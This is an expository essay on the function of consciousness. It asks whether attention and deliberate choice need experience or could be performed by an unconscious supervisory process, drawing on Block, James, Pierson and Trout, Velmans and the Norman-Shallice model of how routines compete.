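# Attention and choice as the function of consciousness, and whether an unconscious supervisor could do the same work

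## What consciousness, attention, choice and function mean in this argument

People see, hear, feel pain and make decisions, and there is something it is like for them to do so. Philosophers and psychologists who study the function of consciousness ask what difference, if any, this experience makes to how people behave. One answer is that consciousness directs attention and makes deliberate choice possible. One reply is that a control process inside a machine could direct attention and choose without any experience. The strength of this reply depends heavily on what "consciousness", "attention", "choice" and "function" mean, and people use most of these words loosely.

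A woman drives home from work every evening by the same road. Tonight she is going over a quarrel with her sister, and for twenty minutes she steers, brakes and changes gear without thinking about it. Then orange lights flash ahead, and her eyes go to them before she has decided anything. The police have closed the bridge. She slows down, searches for the name of a side street she has never used, and works out that she can go over the hill or along the river. The hill is longer, but the river road floods, and it has rained all day. She takes the hill, and has to stop herself from drifting into the lane for the bridge.

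Philosophers have argued for decades about drives like the first half of hers. In 1968 D. M. Armstrong described a driver on a long, dull road who "comes to" and realises that he has covered many miles "without consciousness of the driving". Armstrong thought that such a driver lacks awareness of his own mind. Stoljar, in *Armstrong’s Just-so story about Consciousness*, objects that the driver has also stopped attending to the road and the gears, so the lapse may be one of attention. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, says that when the driver stops at a red light, it presumably looks as red to him as ever, but he makes little use of what he sees in his reasoning. Or perhaps he uses it normally and then fails to remember it. The three diagnoses differ partly because "consciousness" covers several things.

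### Experience, access and awareness

A state involves experience, or phenomenal consciousness, when there is something it is like to be in it. The lights look a certain way to the driver, and searching for a street name in the dark feels like an effort. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness* (2026) gives the blueness of the ocean, the sound of seagulls and pure joy as examples. Block concedes that he cannot give a non-circular definition of experience, so we can only offer near-synonyms and point to examples, which can easily include more than experience. The philosopher John Searle pointed to the states that begin when a person wakes and last until dreamless sleep, but waking also brings back the ability to reason and act, so his description includes that ability as well as experience.

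Access consciousness, on Block's account, is the availability of information as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight because he wants the definition to include chimpanzees. Once the driver has taken in that the bridge is closed, she can infer that she needs another way home, turn the wheel accordingly, and tell a passenger why. The definition covers what the rest of the system can do with a piece of information, and leaves out how anything feels.

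Awareness here means whether a particular content is conscious, as experiments measure it. Psychologists cannot observe anyone's experience directly, so they ask people what they saw or test whether people can detect a stimulus at better than chance. These measures can disagree. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight. They say they saw nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess whether a line there was vertical or horizontal, they guess reliably. Researchers who rely on report will call such a patient unaware of the line, while those who count reliable guessing as awareness will call the patient aware of it.

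Some psychologists, wanting something they could measure, inferred experience from a person's control over his responses. Block objects that this rules out by definition any experience that has no later effects, and he compares it to defining the quality of a scientific paper as the number of references to it.

We can imagine experience, access and awareness occurring separately. Block imagines "superblindsight" as a case of access without experience. A patient learns to prompt himself, without waiting for an experimenter, until the knowledge that there is a horizontal line in his blind field pops into his head. He can reason from it and act on it, but he insists that he sees nothing. Block knows of no real patient like this.

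Block's example of experience without access is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. He thinks she heard the drill all along but could not use that fact until noon.

Block's third case is a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist George Sperling flashed small grids of letters at people, for example three rows of three for 50 milliseconds. People typically said they could see all or most of the letters, but they could name only about half. If a tone immediately afterwards picked out one row, they could usually name every letter in that row, whichever row it was, but usually no others. Block thinks they experienced nearly all the letters as specific shapes but had access to only some of them at a time. Someone who measured awareness by asking for the letters would conclude that people were aware of only half. Block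 bases his interpretation on introspection and says that the case shows nothing on its own.

Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) note in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* that some leading theorists of consciousness, including Stanislas Dehaene and Michael Graziano, have questioned the distinction between experience and access. Block himself allows that the two may in fact be much the same thing, though the concepts differ. We still need to distinguish the concepts before we can argue about whether they refer to the same thing.

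### Attention and choice

Attention is the selection of some information for deeper processing, which leaves less processing for the rest. Juliani and colleagues extend it beyond the senses to thoughts, memories and feelings. The driver, for example, spends most of her journey attending to a quarrel.

Flashing lights capture a person's attention whatever she is doing. When she looks for a street name, her goal directs her attention, and she passes over shop signs and parked cars. Psychologists call this second kind top-down attention. Those who say that consciousness directs attention usually mean this kind, since no special faculty is needed to explain why people look at flashing lights.

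The definition of attention deliberately leaves out experience. According to *Conscious Attention and Evolution*, much attention occurs outside awareness, but experience without attention is harder to establish. If attention were conscious by definition, no experiment could bear on either claim.

"Choice" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a system chooses whenever it does one of several things it could have done. The driver chose in this sense at every junction on the familiar road, though she acted from habit and compared nothing. In the strong sense, choice is deliberate, and a system selects an action by comparing options and reasons. Stoljar, explaining Armstrong, describes a man who knows two routes to his pub and imagines taking each. He foresees running into a certain logician on one, so he takes the other. The driver chooses between the hill and the river in the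 same way.

Having chosen the hill, she still has to keep out of the lane for the bridge. This takes what psychologists call cognitive control, the processes that keep behaviour in line with a goal despite habit or distraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consciousness describes a trade-off that fits her case. Automatic processes are quick but fixed, whereas the controlled ones that people call conscious are slow and effortful, and are most useful when a problem is new. "Conscious" here could mean experience or access. The encyclopedia links flexible control to both, though most closely to a third kind of consciousness, awareness of one's own mental states.

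### Three questions about function

*Consciousness and its function* (Rosenthal, 2008) distinguishes two questions about whether consciousness is useful. The first is whether it helps a person to be conscious, and to be conscious of things around her. It plainly does; a driver, for example, does better awake than asleep. The second, much harder question is whether it also helps her for her mental states to be conscious, when the same states might have occurred without being conscious. *What the functions of consciousness are* (LeDoux, 2025) argues that the answer may also vary with the kind of consciousness. Access consciousness is clearly useful, because information can't guide reasoning or action without reaching the processes responsible for them. The dispute is mainly over whether experience is useful.

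Even with the kind fixed, "What is consciousness for?" runs together three questions:

- **Present use.** What does consciousness do now, in the creatures that have it?
- **Selection.** What effects, if any, led evolution to favour it?
- **Necessity.** What could nothing do without it?

A trait's current use can differ from the use it was selected for. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any animal flew with them. Researchers often don't say which of the two they mean by the function of consciousness, and *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, which introduces a journal issue on the subject, urges them to do so.

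Being necessary for an activity is different from having a function or playing a causal role in it. Stoljar reconstructs Armstrong as arguing that purposive mental activity, such as doing sums in one's head, has a biological function, that consciousness is necessary for it, and that consciousness therefore has a function too. The inference is invalid as it stands. A heart has the function of pumping blood and must be located in space to do so, but being located in space has no function. Something can also play a causal role without being necessary. Block imagines a hydraulic computer, which calculates by moving water. The water plays a causal role in its calculations, but an electrical computer with the same organisation would need no water.

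Claims of necessity also vary in strength. Stoljar takes Armstrong to mean that purposive mental activity brings consciousness with it in every possible world. A single possible counterexample would refute that claim, even if nobody ever built it. A machine that did the job without consciousness would not refute the weaker claim that a brain like ours needs consciousness to do it.

The encyclopedia adds that, in some senses of the word, being conscious is just filling a role. Access consciousness, for example, may simply be making information widely available for reasoning and action, in which case any machine that did this would have access consciousness. Experience may instead be one of several ways to get a job done, the one that happened to evolve in our ancestors' brains. A machine might then do the same job without experience, but whether experience is like that remains open.

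### The argument, step by step

A supervisor is a higher-level process, inside a system, that monitors lower processes and biases which of them wins control. It is a part of the machine and never a person watching over it. The argument runs:

1. If consciousness contributes anything to behaviour, it does so by directing attention and making deliberate choices.
2. A supervisory process in a machine could do both.
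3. It could do them without experience.
4. So a system without experience could have whatever consciousness contributes to behaviour.

Step (1) is conditional, so someone who thinks that consciousness contributes nothing can accept it. "Could" in steps (2) and (3) means "could in principle", whether or not anyone has built the machine. In this argument, an unconscious supervisor is one without experience, though it may well have access consciousness. A supervisor that compares options needs information available for reasoning and for guiding action, which is most of what Block's definition requires.

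The conclusion is about whether experience is necessary, so (4) does not imply that experience does nothing in people. Similarly, the electrical computer works without water, but the water in the hydraulic computer still plays a part in how that computer works.

How much (4) covers depends on how strictly one takes (1). Pierson and Trout (2005), in *What is Consciousness For?*, take it very strictly. They hold that consciousness makes voluntary attention possible, which in turn makes voluntary movement possible, and that being conscious brings no adaptive benefit except through such movement. Others list more functions; the encyclopedia includes social coordination, a unified picture of the world, and the power of pains and pleasures to motivate us just by how they feel. A defender of the argument could try to bring all of these under attention and choice. If she cannot, she has to say that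 consciousness works *chiefly* through attention and choice, and weaken (4) to the claim that a system without experience could have the chief part of what consciousness contributes. That weaker claim might not cover the hurtfulness of pain, for instance.

The argument also fails if a word changes meaning between steps, and "consciousness" is the word most likely to do so. If (1) is about access consciousness, it is easy to believe, but then (4) means only that a system could have the benefits of access without experience. That leaves open what experience might add. For the argument to be about experience, (1) has to be about experience too, and that needs separate support. Block's main criticism of the literature is that writers skip this step. Searle, for example, discussed epileptic patients who keep walking or driving mechanically during a seizure but cope badly with anything new. He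 called them totally unconscious and attributed the flexibility they had lost to consciousness. Block replies that this transfers an obvious function of access to experience without argument. The patients' thinking and planning have plainly suffered, but nobody has given a reason to believe that the wall they turn at has stopped looking red to them.

The opposite mistake is to define experience as having no effects. Juliani and colleagues come close when they write that phenomenal consciousness "by definition precludes" a functional role, and they appeal to zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly as we do but have no experience. Starting from that definition settles the question before step (1). Block defines experience only as distinct from any function, so it could still have effects.

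The meaning of "attention" can shift just as easily. Pierson and Trout use "volitional attention" to mean an effort that a conscious organism makes based on what it experiences. If "attention" has that meaning in (3), the step becomes the contradictory claim that a machine without experience could make an effort that only a conscious being can make. If it has that meaning only in (1), and in (2) it means that the machine gives some inputs more weight than others, the contradiction disappears but the argument fails, because the machine is no longer doing the job attributed to consciousness in (1).

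The same goes for "choice". For Pierson and Trout, a voluntary act is free in a sense that excludes determinism, chance and the running of any program, so no programmed supervisor could perform one. They can therefore hold a very strong form of (1) and still reject (2). If "choice" in (2) means comparing the hill with the river and letting the comparison settle which way the car goes, it has to mean that in (1) as well. The definitions of top-down attention and deliberate choice given above include neither experience nor freedom from causes. Someone who thinks these definitions leave out what matters about attending or choosing should object to step (1).

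## The case that consciousness exists to direct attention and make choices

Those who have argued at length for a link between consciousness, attention and choice usually go further than the conditional in step (1) and hold that experience does affect what people do, by steering their attention and settling their choices. The American philosopher and psychologist William James made an early case for this view.

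James was arguing against the biologist T. H. Huxley, who had compared the consciousness of animals to a locomotive's steam whistle, which is sounded by the engine but has no effect on it. Huxley thought the same was true of people. In his view, when a woman feels herself decide to stand up, the feeling is a sign of the brain state that makes her stand, but doesn't help cause the movement. The dispute was therefore about experience from the start, and James could not have answered Huxley just by pointing out that people reason and plan.

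### James on selection and effort

In *Are We Automata?* (1879), James thought that general arguments about brains and consciousness cancel out. He recounts that Huxley began with a headless frog, which makes sensible-looking movements although it probably feels nothing, and concluded that human intelligence owes nothing to feeling either. The philosopher G. H. Lewes began with people, whose feelings seem to guide them, and concluded that there must be some dim feeling in the frog's spinal cord. Since neither could refute the other, James proposed to look for circumstantial evidence by asking what defect a large brain has and whether consciousness could correct it.

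James thought the trouble with a large brain was its unreliability. If a physiologist removes a frog's cerebral hemispheres, the frog becomes almost a machine, and croaks once for each pinch under the arms. With its brain intact, it may croak, leap, swell up or do nothing. The intact brain responds to much slighter cues, which lets the animal adapt to its circumstances, but James thought that, left to itself, it would be as likely to do a crazy thing as a sensible one. He compared its performances to throws of dice, and thought consciousness could help by loading the dice in favour of the animal's interests.

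Loading dice is a kind of selection, and James believed consciousness always selects. He argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that it picks out one of the things before it, emphasises that one and suppresses the others as far as it can. He found this at every level, from noticing to reasoning. People ignore so much of what reaches their eyes that a man can be blind in one eye for years and not know it.

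All this makes it plausible that a large brain needs something to bias it, but another part of the brain might do that without experience. James answered that a merely physical thing has no interests that could supply the bias. A locomotive will take its train through an open drawbridge as readily as anywhere else. On his view, survival becomes a goal only when some conscious being wants it, and until then it is just something that may or may not happen. But if evolution has given a brain a standing bias towards food and away from fire, that bias will affect its choices in the same way whether or not we call it an interest.

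James also observed that consciousness is intense when we hesitate, most of all before something like a dangerous leap, and minimal in quick, habitual action. We should expect this pattern if consciousness steers action, since habits stay on course by themselves and steering could help when we hesitate. James thought the pattern would be meaningless if consciousness did nothing.

A hesitating brain does more work than one following a habit, and experience might accompany that extra work without contributing to it. A locomotive's whistle, Huxley's comparison for consciousness, sounds mostly near stations and crossings, where the driver has something to decide, but it has no effect on the engine. James found it inconceivable that consciousness should have no part in a business "which it so faithfully attends", but Huxley's comparison allows it to attend faithfully and still have no effect.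 To test which view is right, we would need two brains doing the same work, one with experience and one without, and nobody knows how to arrange that. Someone who thinks that experience just is part of the brain's work will say that the idea of two such brains makes no sense.

James thought that making a hard choice is a matter of attention. His chapter on the will, reproduced in the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology, describes a drunkard who finds a new excuse for each drink, such as that it is a new brand he ought to try, that it is Christmas, or that it is just this once. He can think of the drink in any way except as being a drunkard. James says that if he can once keep that description in mind, he is not likely to remain a drunkard for long. He is physically able to put down the glass. His difficulty is keeping that thought in mind, and once he does, his body follows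 by itself. On this view, even a paralysed man who tries to lift his arm has fully willed the movement, although the arm doesn't move.

James put this as a pair of inequalities. Let *P* be the strength of the drunkard's craving, *I* the strength of his better intention and *E* his effort of attention. Then

*I* < *P*, but *I* + *E* > *P*.

The intention loses on its own and wins with effort behind it. (James adds that attention is not quite everything. Sometimes rival thoughts stay in view, and we need a further act of consent, which he says he cannot analyse.)

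On this account, directing attention and choosing deliberately are very nearly the same job, but the account does not establish that the *feeling* of effort helps to do it. James discusses a suggestion by the German psychologist Theodor Lipps that we feel effort when two mental forces are cancelling each other out. If so, the feeling only shows that force is being lost, and effort, *E*, is not a third force. The craving and the intention would oppose each other as brain processes, and effort would be how that conflict feels. James admitted the "fascinating simplicity" of such a view and saw no reason for science to give it up. He believed that we are free to make more or less effort, but he said that psychology could not settle this and that his own reasons were ethical.

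Freedom is a separate matter. Earlier events could fix exactly how much effort the drunkard makes, and that effort could still affect what he chooses. James needed evidence that the felt effort helps cause the choice rather than just reflecting it, and he had none.

### Pierson and Trout's Key Question

Pierson and Trout take from James the idea that will is effort of attention, and build a theory of the function of consciousness on it. They divide consciousness into a passive part, experience, which the brain produces, and an active part, the effort of sustaining attention, which acts back on the brain. The theory runs as follows:

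1. Unconscious processes in the brain put things into experience, some at its centre and others at its edges, or "fringe".
2. These experiences inform the creature about what it could attend to. Some of them, such as pains, also push it one way or the other.
3. The creature makes an effort, and either keeps its attention on something for longer than the brain would have done by default or brings something in from the fringe.
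4. The brain does the rest, including any movement that follows.

The fringe matters because it supplies the options. I can't decide to think about something unless I am already at least dimly aware of it. When the driver at the closed bridge is considering the river road, she can turn her attention to the hill only if it is already at the edge of her mind. If she were aware of only one thing, she could only keep thinking about it or stop.

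Pierson and Trout illustrate the process with a riddle: should the law let a man marry his widow's sister? Many people first think "Why not?" and then have a slight feeling that something is wrong. If they follow it up, they ask what a widow is and see that the man is dead. The feeling comes by itself, but following it up takes effort, and they could let it pass.

It describes well what solving the riddle is like. But as Pierson and Trout themselves say, some unconscious process must have detected the trouble before the solver felt anything. That same process might also have redirected her attention, with the feeling as a by-product.

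They call this sort of challenge the Key Question. For every theory of what consciousness is for, they ask whether consciousness itself has a causal part in the function or whether neural processes do all of it. They use this question to dismiss many rival theories. To the proposal that consciousness is for detecting things, for example, they reply that as far as anyone knows, neural processes do all the detecting.

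They argue that their own theory passes because neural processes are deterministic, or at least follow fixed probabilities, and so cannot by themselves produce an effort that is free in their strong sense. Experience then has a function, because a free effort needs something to aim at, and they think such an effort cannot use information in the form neurons carry it.

The case depends almost entirely on the claim that our choices are free. They offer two main arguments for it. One is that we are directly aware of acting freely. James agreed that effort seems free, but thought psychology could not determine whether it is. The other is that determinism undermines itself, because a determinist must believe whatever his causes make him believe, true or not. But a cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. If the flashing lights and police cars cause the driver to believe that the bridge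 is closed, that does not make her belief any less reasonable.

Pierson and Trout acknowledge that their theory needs either a new force of nature or a radically new property of a known one, and that nobody knows how effort would act on the brain. They compare this ignorance to that of physicists in 1819, who had just discovered that electricity affects magnets but could not say how. But those physicists had seen a compass needle move, whereas nobody has yet observed an effort of attention changing a brain in a way that the brain's own processes could not account for.

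Without that kind of freedom, Pierson and Trout's Key Question becomes an objection to their own view. Sustaining attention would be just another neural process, and they say that it would then bring no benefit beyond those of automatic action.

### Why pain hurts

A different argument, which James shares with Pierson and Trout, does not depend on free will and starts from how experiences feel. Burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation feel bad, and food, rest and warmth mostly feel good. James considers Herbert Spencer and others' explanation that natural selection killed off animals that enjoyed what harmed them or disliked what helped them. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within four or five minutes.

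James noticed that this explanation works only if the enjoyment causes the animal to keep its head under water. If feelings had no effects, natural selection could not act on them. Burning could feel delightful and breathing agonizing, and animals would still flee fires and keep breathing. Pierson and Trout extend the point beyond pleasure and pain. If experience had no effects, we might expect some of it to be reversed, with loud noises sounding soft or heavy things feeling light, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if all of it matched the world by chance.

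I think this is the best argument in this group because it concerns why experience has the character it has, as well as the fact that it occurs when the brain is busy. Saying that experience comes along with the processing doesn't explain that character. A follower of Huxley can add that laws of nature make brain states that drive an animal away from something also feel bad. Selection would then favour the brain states, and the right feelings would come with them. But he has to accept those convenient laws without explanation.

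Another possibility is that being in pain just is being in a state that makes a creature try to get away, along with whatever else such states do. The fit between pain and its use would then be unsurprising, because making the creature try to get away would be part of what pain is. On this view, pain would contribute to behaviour, but anything in the same kind of state would also be in pain, whatever it was made of.

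Even if the argument succeeds, it might not support step (1), because it would show that pain does something, and pain might not work through attention and choice. Pierson and Trout think it does. They say that a reflex can pull a hand from a stove without any feeling, and that pain exists to motivate the free part of us by setting a goal that is hard to ignore. They point out that a person born unable to feel pain could decide to sit reading on a red-hot stove. But that person may also lack the nerve signals that normally lead to pain, so we can't tell from this case whether the signals or the feeling of pain would have made them get up.

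Strong feelings can also shut choice down. A person running from a tiger should not stop to examine its teeth, and on Pierson and Trout's account terror prevents this by crowding everything else out of her mind. They wonder why the brain doesn't simply switch off voluntary attention in emergencies, and suggest, rather speculatively, that the creature may benefit from knowing why it has lost control. James describes pain as stopping a movement at once, so that a man can hardly cut himself slowly on purpose. If pain can stop the hand without waiting for a choice, then attention and choice are at most the main way consciousness has its effects, not the only way.

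### Attention for learning, and abilities that may need consciousness

*A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection* (Bryson, 2012) proposes that conscious attention might matter less for what a creature does now than for what it learns to do later. The proposal rests partly on an experiment by Rapp and colleagues in which rhesus monkeys learned the order of several items from pairs, much as a person told that A beats B and B beats C can work out that A beats C. Younger monkeys took longer over some pairs than others, and psychologists had attributed this to the reasoning that the harder pairs required. Old monkeys chose just as well, but they were faster on every pair and showed no such pattern. They fell behind only when the experimenters changed which choices earned a reward, because, unlike the younger monkeys, they did not learn the new scheme.

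Bryson concludes that the younger monkeys were using the extra time to look for something better, though they did not need it to choose, and that the less certain a monkey was, the longer it looked. She also cites a study in which rats could learn a touch-screen task only if the experimenters put an obstacle in front of the screen. Having to climb over it apparently slowed them down enough to notice what brought a reward. She likens conscious attention to a searchlight. In many cases the animal would select the same action without conscious attention, and faster.

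This changes the role of consciousness but still leaves it some part in choice. Bryson thinks it likely that an animal picks a candidate action quickly, then holds it back for a moment, in which it may find a better one. On this account, the driver might have taken the hill anyway, and thinking it over would mainly help by preparing her better for the next time it rains.

The rat study is fairly good evidence that slowing down helps learning, because the experimenters changed the rats' speed and the learning changed with it. It is not evidence about experience. Bryson says that she and her colleagues assume a link between the time spent searching and the feeling of awareness, and have yet to demonstrate it in the laboratory. She also starts from a functionalist account of consciousness. If consciousness is whatever plays this part in learning, then it contributes by definition, and a machine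 with limited capacity that needed to learn could use it too. Someone who doubts that experience does anything will not accept that account.

Mogi, in *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy* (2024), keeps closer to the older view, listing abilities that may be special to consciousness, including flexible control of attention, coping with new situations, and choice and decision making. He models his term "conscious supremacy" on "quantum supremacy", the ability of a quantum computer to solve problems that an ordinary computer could solve in principle but not in a practical amount of time. Mogi suggests that a brain may similarly be able to do some computations efficiently with consciousness that it could not finish in a useful time without it.

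To find them, he proposes taking all the computations that people can do, removing those that artificial systems can do, and looking for the work of consciousness in the remainder. The method depends on the artificial systems being unconscious, which Mogi adopts as a starting hypothesis. It also cannot distinguish a task that needs consciousness from one that engineers have not yet automated. As he notes, chess and Go were once in the remainder but no longer are.

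Mogi grants that he has not yet specifically identified any computation unique to consciousness. He lists attention and choice largely because people usually do these things consciously, which repeats James's observation about hesitation. His claim is also weaker than it may sound, because it allows that an unconscious system could do the same computations in principle, which is all that steps (2) and (3) of the argument require.

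### What people lose with practice

Learning a skill is closer to an experiment, because the same person does the same task first with full awareness of its details and later with much less. A learner driver must think about the brake, the mirror and the wheel separately. With practice, a single intention to turn left sets off the whole sequence, and she stops noticing the parts. Pierson and Trout compare this to recording a series of keystrokes so that one key runs them all. They ask why experience should fade at the same time as voluntary control if voluntary control is not its purpose.

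In *When Skill Becomes Automatic*, Baars describes an experiment by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Lois Imber on people who have reached this stage. They taught people a simple code in which a letter became a shape and a number, so that B was "triangle 2" and L was "circle 3". People in a preliminary group said they were still conscious of the steps after coding two sentences, but not after six. The researchers then had one group practice on two sentences and another on six. They called some people "Bosses" and others "Assistants", and left the rest without a label, although everyone did the same task.

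When everyone did the coding again, the Bosses and the people without labels did about as well as before. The Assistants who had practised on only two sentences did as well as the Bosses, but those who had practised on six made four times as many errors as before and took 40 per cent longer.

Baars thinks the well-practised Assistants could no longer check their own work. Their label suggested that they were not very competent, and because they were no longer aware of the steps, they had no evidence against it. People who were still aware of the steps could see that they were doing them properly. He concludes that awareness of the details of an action, voluntary control over them and the ability to correct them go together.

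The experiment does not show that losing awareness by itself made anyone worse, since the well-practised Bosses had lost it too and did fine. Nor did the researchers measure whether the Assistants could check themselves; Baars infers this from their results. The harm may instead have come from too much attention. Bryson mentions that athletes and musicians often report being more accurate when they don't attend to the details of what they are doing. An Assistant whose confidence had been shaken might have started to watch her own steps and done worse as a result.

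Even if Baars is right, practice reduces access as well as changing experience, because it combines the steps into a routine whose parts the person can no longer report or reason about. Another result that Pierson and Trout cite, from Baars and a colleague, has the same problem. Some people who heard a click each time a single nerve cell controlling a muscle fired learned in about half an hour to control the cell well enough to play drum rolls. When the experimenters masked the clicks or made them too faint to hear consciously, people did not gain control. An unheard click probably reaches less of the brain than a heard one, so the experiment leaves open whether people needed the experience of the click or only wider access to it.

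Baars's explanation of what awareness does for a skill also suggests that consciousness provides access. When we catch a grammatical slip in a sentence we are about to say, we know that it is wrong but usually cannot state the rule. Baars infers that many unconscious systems, rather than consciousness, do the checking. Consciousness makes the sentence available to them, much as an announcement in a building reaches everyone who might know what to do about it.

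### Velmans's objection

Velmans (1991) argues in *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?* that consciousness does none of the work psychologists had credited it with, including identifying new or complex things, choosing, learning, remembering and planning. He thinks that focal attention, the concentrated processing a person gives to one thing at a time, does all of this, and that experience is nearly always one of its results. When focal attention is missing, experience is missing too and the task goes badly, so people can easily blame the missing experience for a failure that the missing attention caused.

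His case draws on experiments in which people seem to take in the meaning of words they cannot report, and on ordinary activities such as talking. In Mogi's summary of the speech example, the tongue may change shape as many as twelve times a second, and a minute of talk can involve 10,000 to 15,000 events in the nerves and muscles. A speaker is aware of almost none of this, though she is usually aware of what she is talking about. The example therefore shows that experience does not manage the details of speech, but experience may still play a part in deciding what to say.

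Velmans's objection applies to nearly every argument above that infers what experience does from when it occurs. Hesitation, unfamiliar tasks and the early stages of a skill all demand focal attention, so if he is right, they would all involve experience whether or not that experience had any effect.

Pierson and Trout cite Velmans and agree that there is no evidence that experience does any processing. They compare consciousness to a top manager of the brain who does not work on the assembly line. In their view, its job is to tell the free part of us where to direct effort. Velmans could ask what the manager does that is not more processing, and Pierson and Trout would have to appeal to free will again.

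Baars's account amounts to a second reply to Velmans, though Baars does not mention him. Experience could be a result of attention and still be useful, because other systems may use that result. Velmans therefore has to show both that experience comes at the end of focal processing and that nothing later depends on it. This matters especially if Bryson is right about learning, since an experience that came too late to affect one choice could still affect the next. But Baars's reply establishes only that something has to make the result widely available. If the brain's signals do that by themselves, experience may still be unnecessary.

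Velmans ultimately disagrees with Huxley. He holds that conscious states are causally effective from a first-person perspective, and that first-person accounts complement the scientist's account and cannot be reduced to it. On his view, the driver is right to say that she took the hill because she remembered the river flooding, and a scientist would also be right to explain the same turn of the wheel by describing her brain, without mentioning anything she felt. This lets us say that experience affects what we do, but the scientist's account does not include experience as a separate step.

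## How a supervisory control system overrides habit

Psychologists had a mechanical account of willed action by the time Velmans wrote. In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) set out a model of how people act against their habits, which they revised for a book chapter in 1986. In the model, learned routines compete automatically to control what a person does, and a supervisor can help some and hinder others. The model therefore specifies what the supervisor in step (2) of the argument does and how it does it.

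### How routines compete

The basic unit of the model is the schema, a learned routine for an action or a mental operation. Schemas come in layers. When a person starts to drive, her schema for driving activates schemas for steering, slowing, overtaking and turning, and these activate others for braking, changing gear and signalling.

A schema is dormant while it is stored in memory and doesn't affect what the person is doing. It is activated when something readies it for use and gives it an activation value, a number that measures how strongly it competes with other schemas. It is selected when that value passes a threshold, and it then controls the person's movements or thoughts.

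A schema gets some of its activation from the larger schema it belongs to and some from its trigger conditions, the circumstances in which it ought to run. The better the present situation matches those conditions, the more activation the schema gets. Driving readies the braking schema, for example, but the driver doesn't brake until she sees brake lights ahead.

Schemas also act on each other. Norman and Shallice give the example of a skilled typist typing the word "very". While her left index finger goes to the *v*, her left middle finger can already be moving towards the *e*, so the two movements cooperate. The *v* and the *r* conflict because both need the left index finger. Schemas that need the same finger, or the same mental mechanism, inhibit each other, each lowering the other's activation. This magnifies any difference in their activation, so two incompatible schemas will rarely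 pass their thresholds together.

Norman and Shallice call the whole process contention scheduling. A schema runs because its activation has passed its threshold, not because any part of the process compares the schemas and picks the best one. Once started, it normally keeps running until it reaches its goal, even if its activation falls, so competition matters most when an action begins.

Norman and Shallice cite experiments in which people had to respond to a signal while moving a limb. People responded more slowly if the signal came at the start or end of the movement than in the middle. The slowing at the end fits the model because to stop a limb a person has to start using other muscles, which is a new action. When a physical barrier stopped the limb instead, the slowing at the end disappeared, as the model predicts.

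### What the supervisor adds

Contention scheduling is enough for an ordinary drive home. It fails when a person has no suitable schema, or when the strongest schema is the wrong one. Norman and Shallice add a supervisor, which monitors what is going on and raises or lowers the activation of schemas. These changes affect which schema wins the competition, but the supervisor never selects one itself. When it stops, activation returns to normal. Its capacity is limited, so it can't support many unfamiliar actions at once.

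Norman and Shallice's account is close to James's account of the drunkard, whose better intention loses to his craving unless he adds an effort of attention, *E*. The supervisor's contribution takes the place of *E*, but it is the output of a mechanism and can also weaken the craving directly. Norman and Shallice call this contribution "will" and treat it as a matter of degree. Lifting an arm takes almost none, while getting out of bed may take none on one morning and a great deal on another. They suggest that this varies because activating the schema for an action brings its consequences to mind, and unpleasant consequences inhibit the schema.

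In this model, "attention" mainly means biasing the competition between actions, whereas top-down attention selects information. The two are connected because Norman and Shallice apply the same principles to mental actions. When the driver at the closed bridge stops going over the quarrel and searches for the name of a side street, the supervisor favors one mental routine over another, which changes what information she processes.

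Norman and Shallice give two reasons to think that the supervisor only biases the competition and doesn't decide it. In one experiment, people first directed their attention to a possible signal and were then distracted, and some of the bias towards the signal remained. They think this fits a bias better than a selection, though a system that selected things directly might also leave traces. Their better evidence is that people sometimes fail to do what they are trying to do. For example, a person who is concentrating on one task can still respond to his own name. That shouldn't happen if attention did the selecting, but it can happen if attention only adds a bias, because a strong enough trigger can overcome it.

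### An example with numbers

Suppose on another evening the driver has to buy milk on her way home. To reach the shop, she must turn left at a junction where she usually goes straight on. Two schemas compete there, "drive home" and "stop at the shop", and each needs an activation above 0.6 to take control. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | "Drive home" | "Stop at the shop" | What she does |
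|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the supervisor | 0.7 | 0.4 | drives home |
| Supervisor adds −0.2 and +0.3 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | goes to the shop |
| Same help, stronger trigger for the habit | 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | drives home |

In the first row, only the habit passes the threshold. In the second, the supervisor reverses the result by lowering one number and raising another. Contention scheduling, not the supervisor, then selects the action.

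In the third row the supervisor helps just as much, but the junction looks exactly as it does every evening, so the habit starts at 1.1. Both schemas are now above the threshold of 0.6, and the outcome depends on how strongly they inhibit each other, which Norman and Shallice leave open. If each schema lowers the other by 15 per cent of its own activation, "drive home" ends at about 0.80 and "stop at the shop" at about 0.57, so she drives home without the milk, although she was trying to remember it. The same inhibition would not change the result in the first two rows.

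Psychologists call it a capture error when a more frequent routine takes over from an intended one that shares features with it. Norman and Shallice repeat the psychologist James Reason's story of a man who went to his garage to drive to work and found himself putting on his boots and gardening jacket. They also repeat William James's story of someone who went upstairs to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed.

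A capture error can also happen because the supervisor lapses. If the driver starts thinking about her sister again just before the junction, the two values go back to 0.7 and 0.4, and she goes straight on. A lapse two miles earlier would do no harm, provided she recovered before the junction. One of the two psychologists made this kind of mistake after deciding not to take another bite of a rich dessert. His attention wandered briefly, and he ate it.

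### Five situations that need the supervisor

Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that seem to take a lot of deliberate attention:

1. tasks that involve planning or making a decision;
2. troubleshooting, when something has gone wrong with an action already under way;
3. tasks that are new or that the person has not learned well;
4. tasks that the person judges to be dangerous or technically difficult;
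5. tasks in which the person has to overcome a strong habit or resist temptation.

In each of these situations, contention scheduling alone is likely to produce a mistake. The driver at the closed bridge faced at least three of them. She had to decide between the hill and the river, she was driving on streets she didn't know, and she had to keep out of her usual lane.

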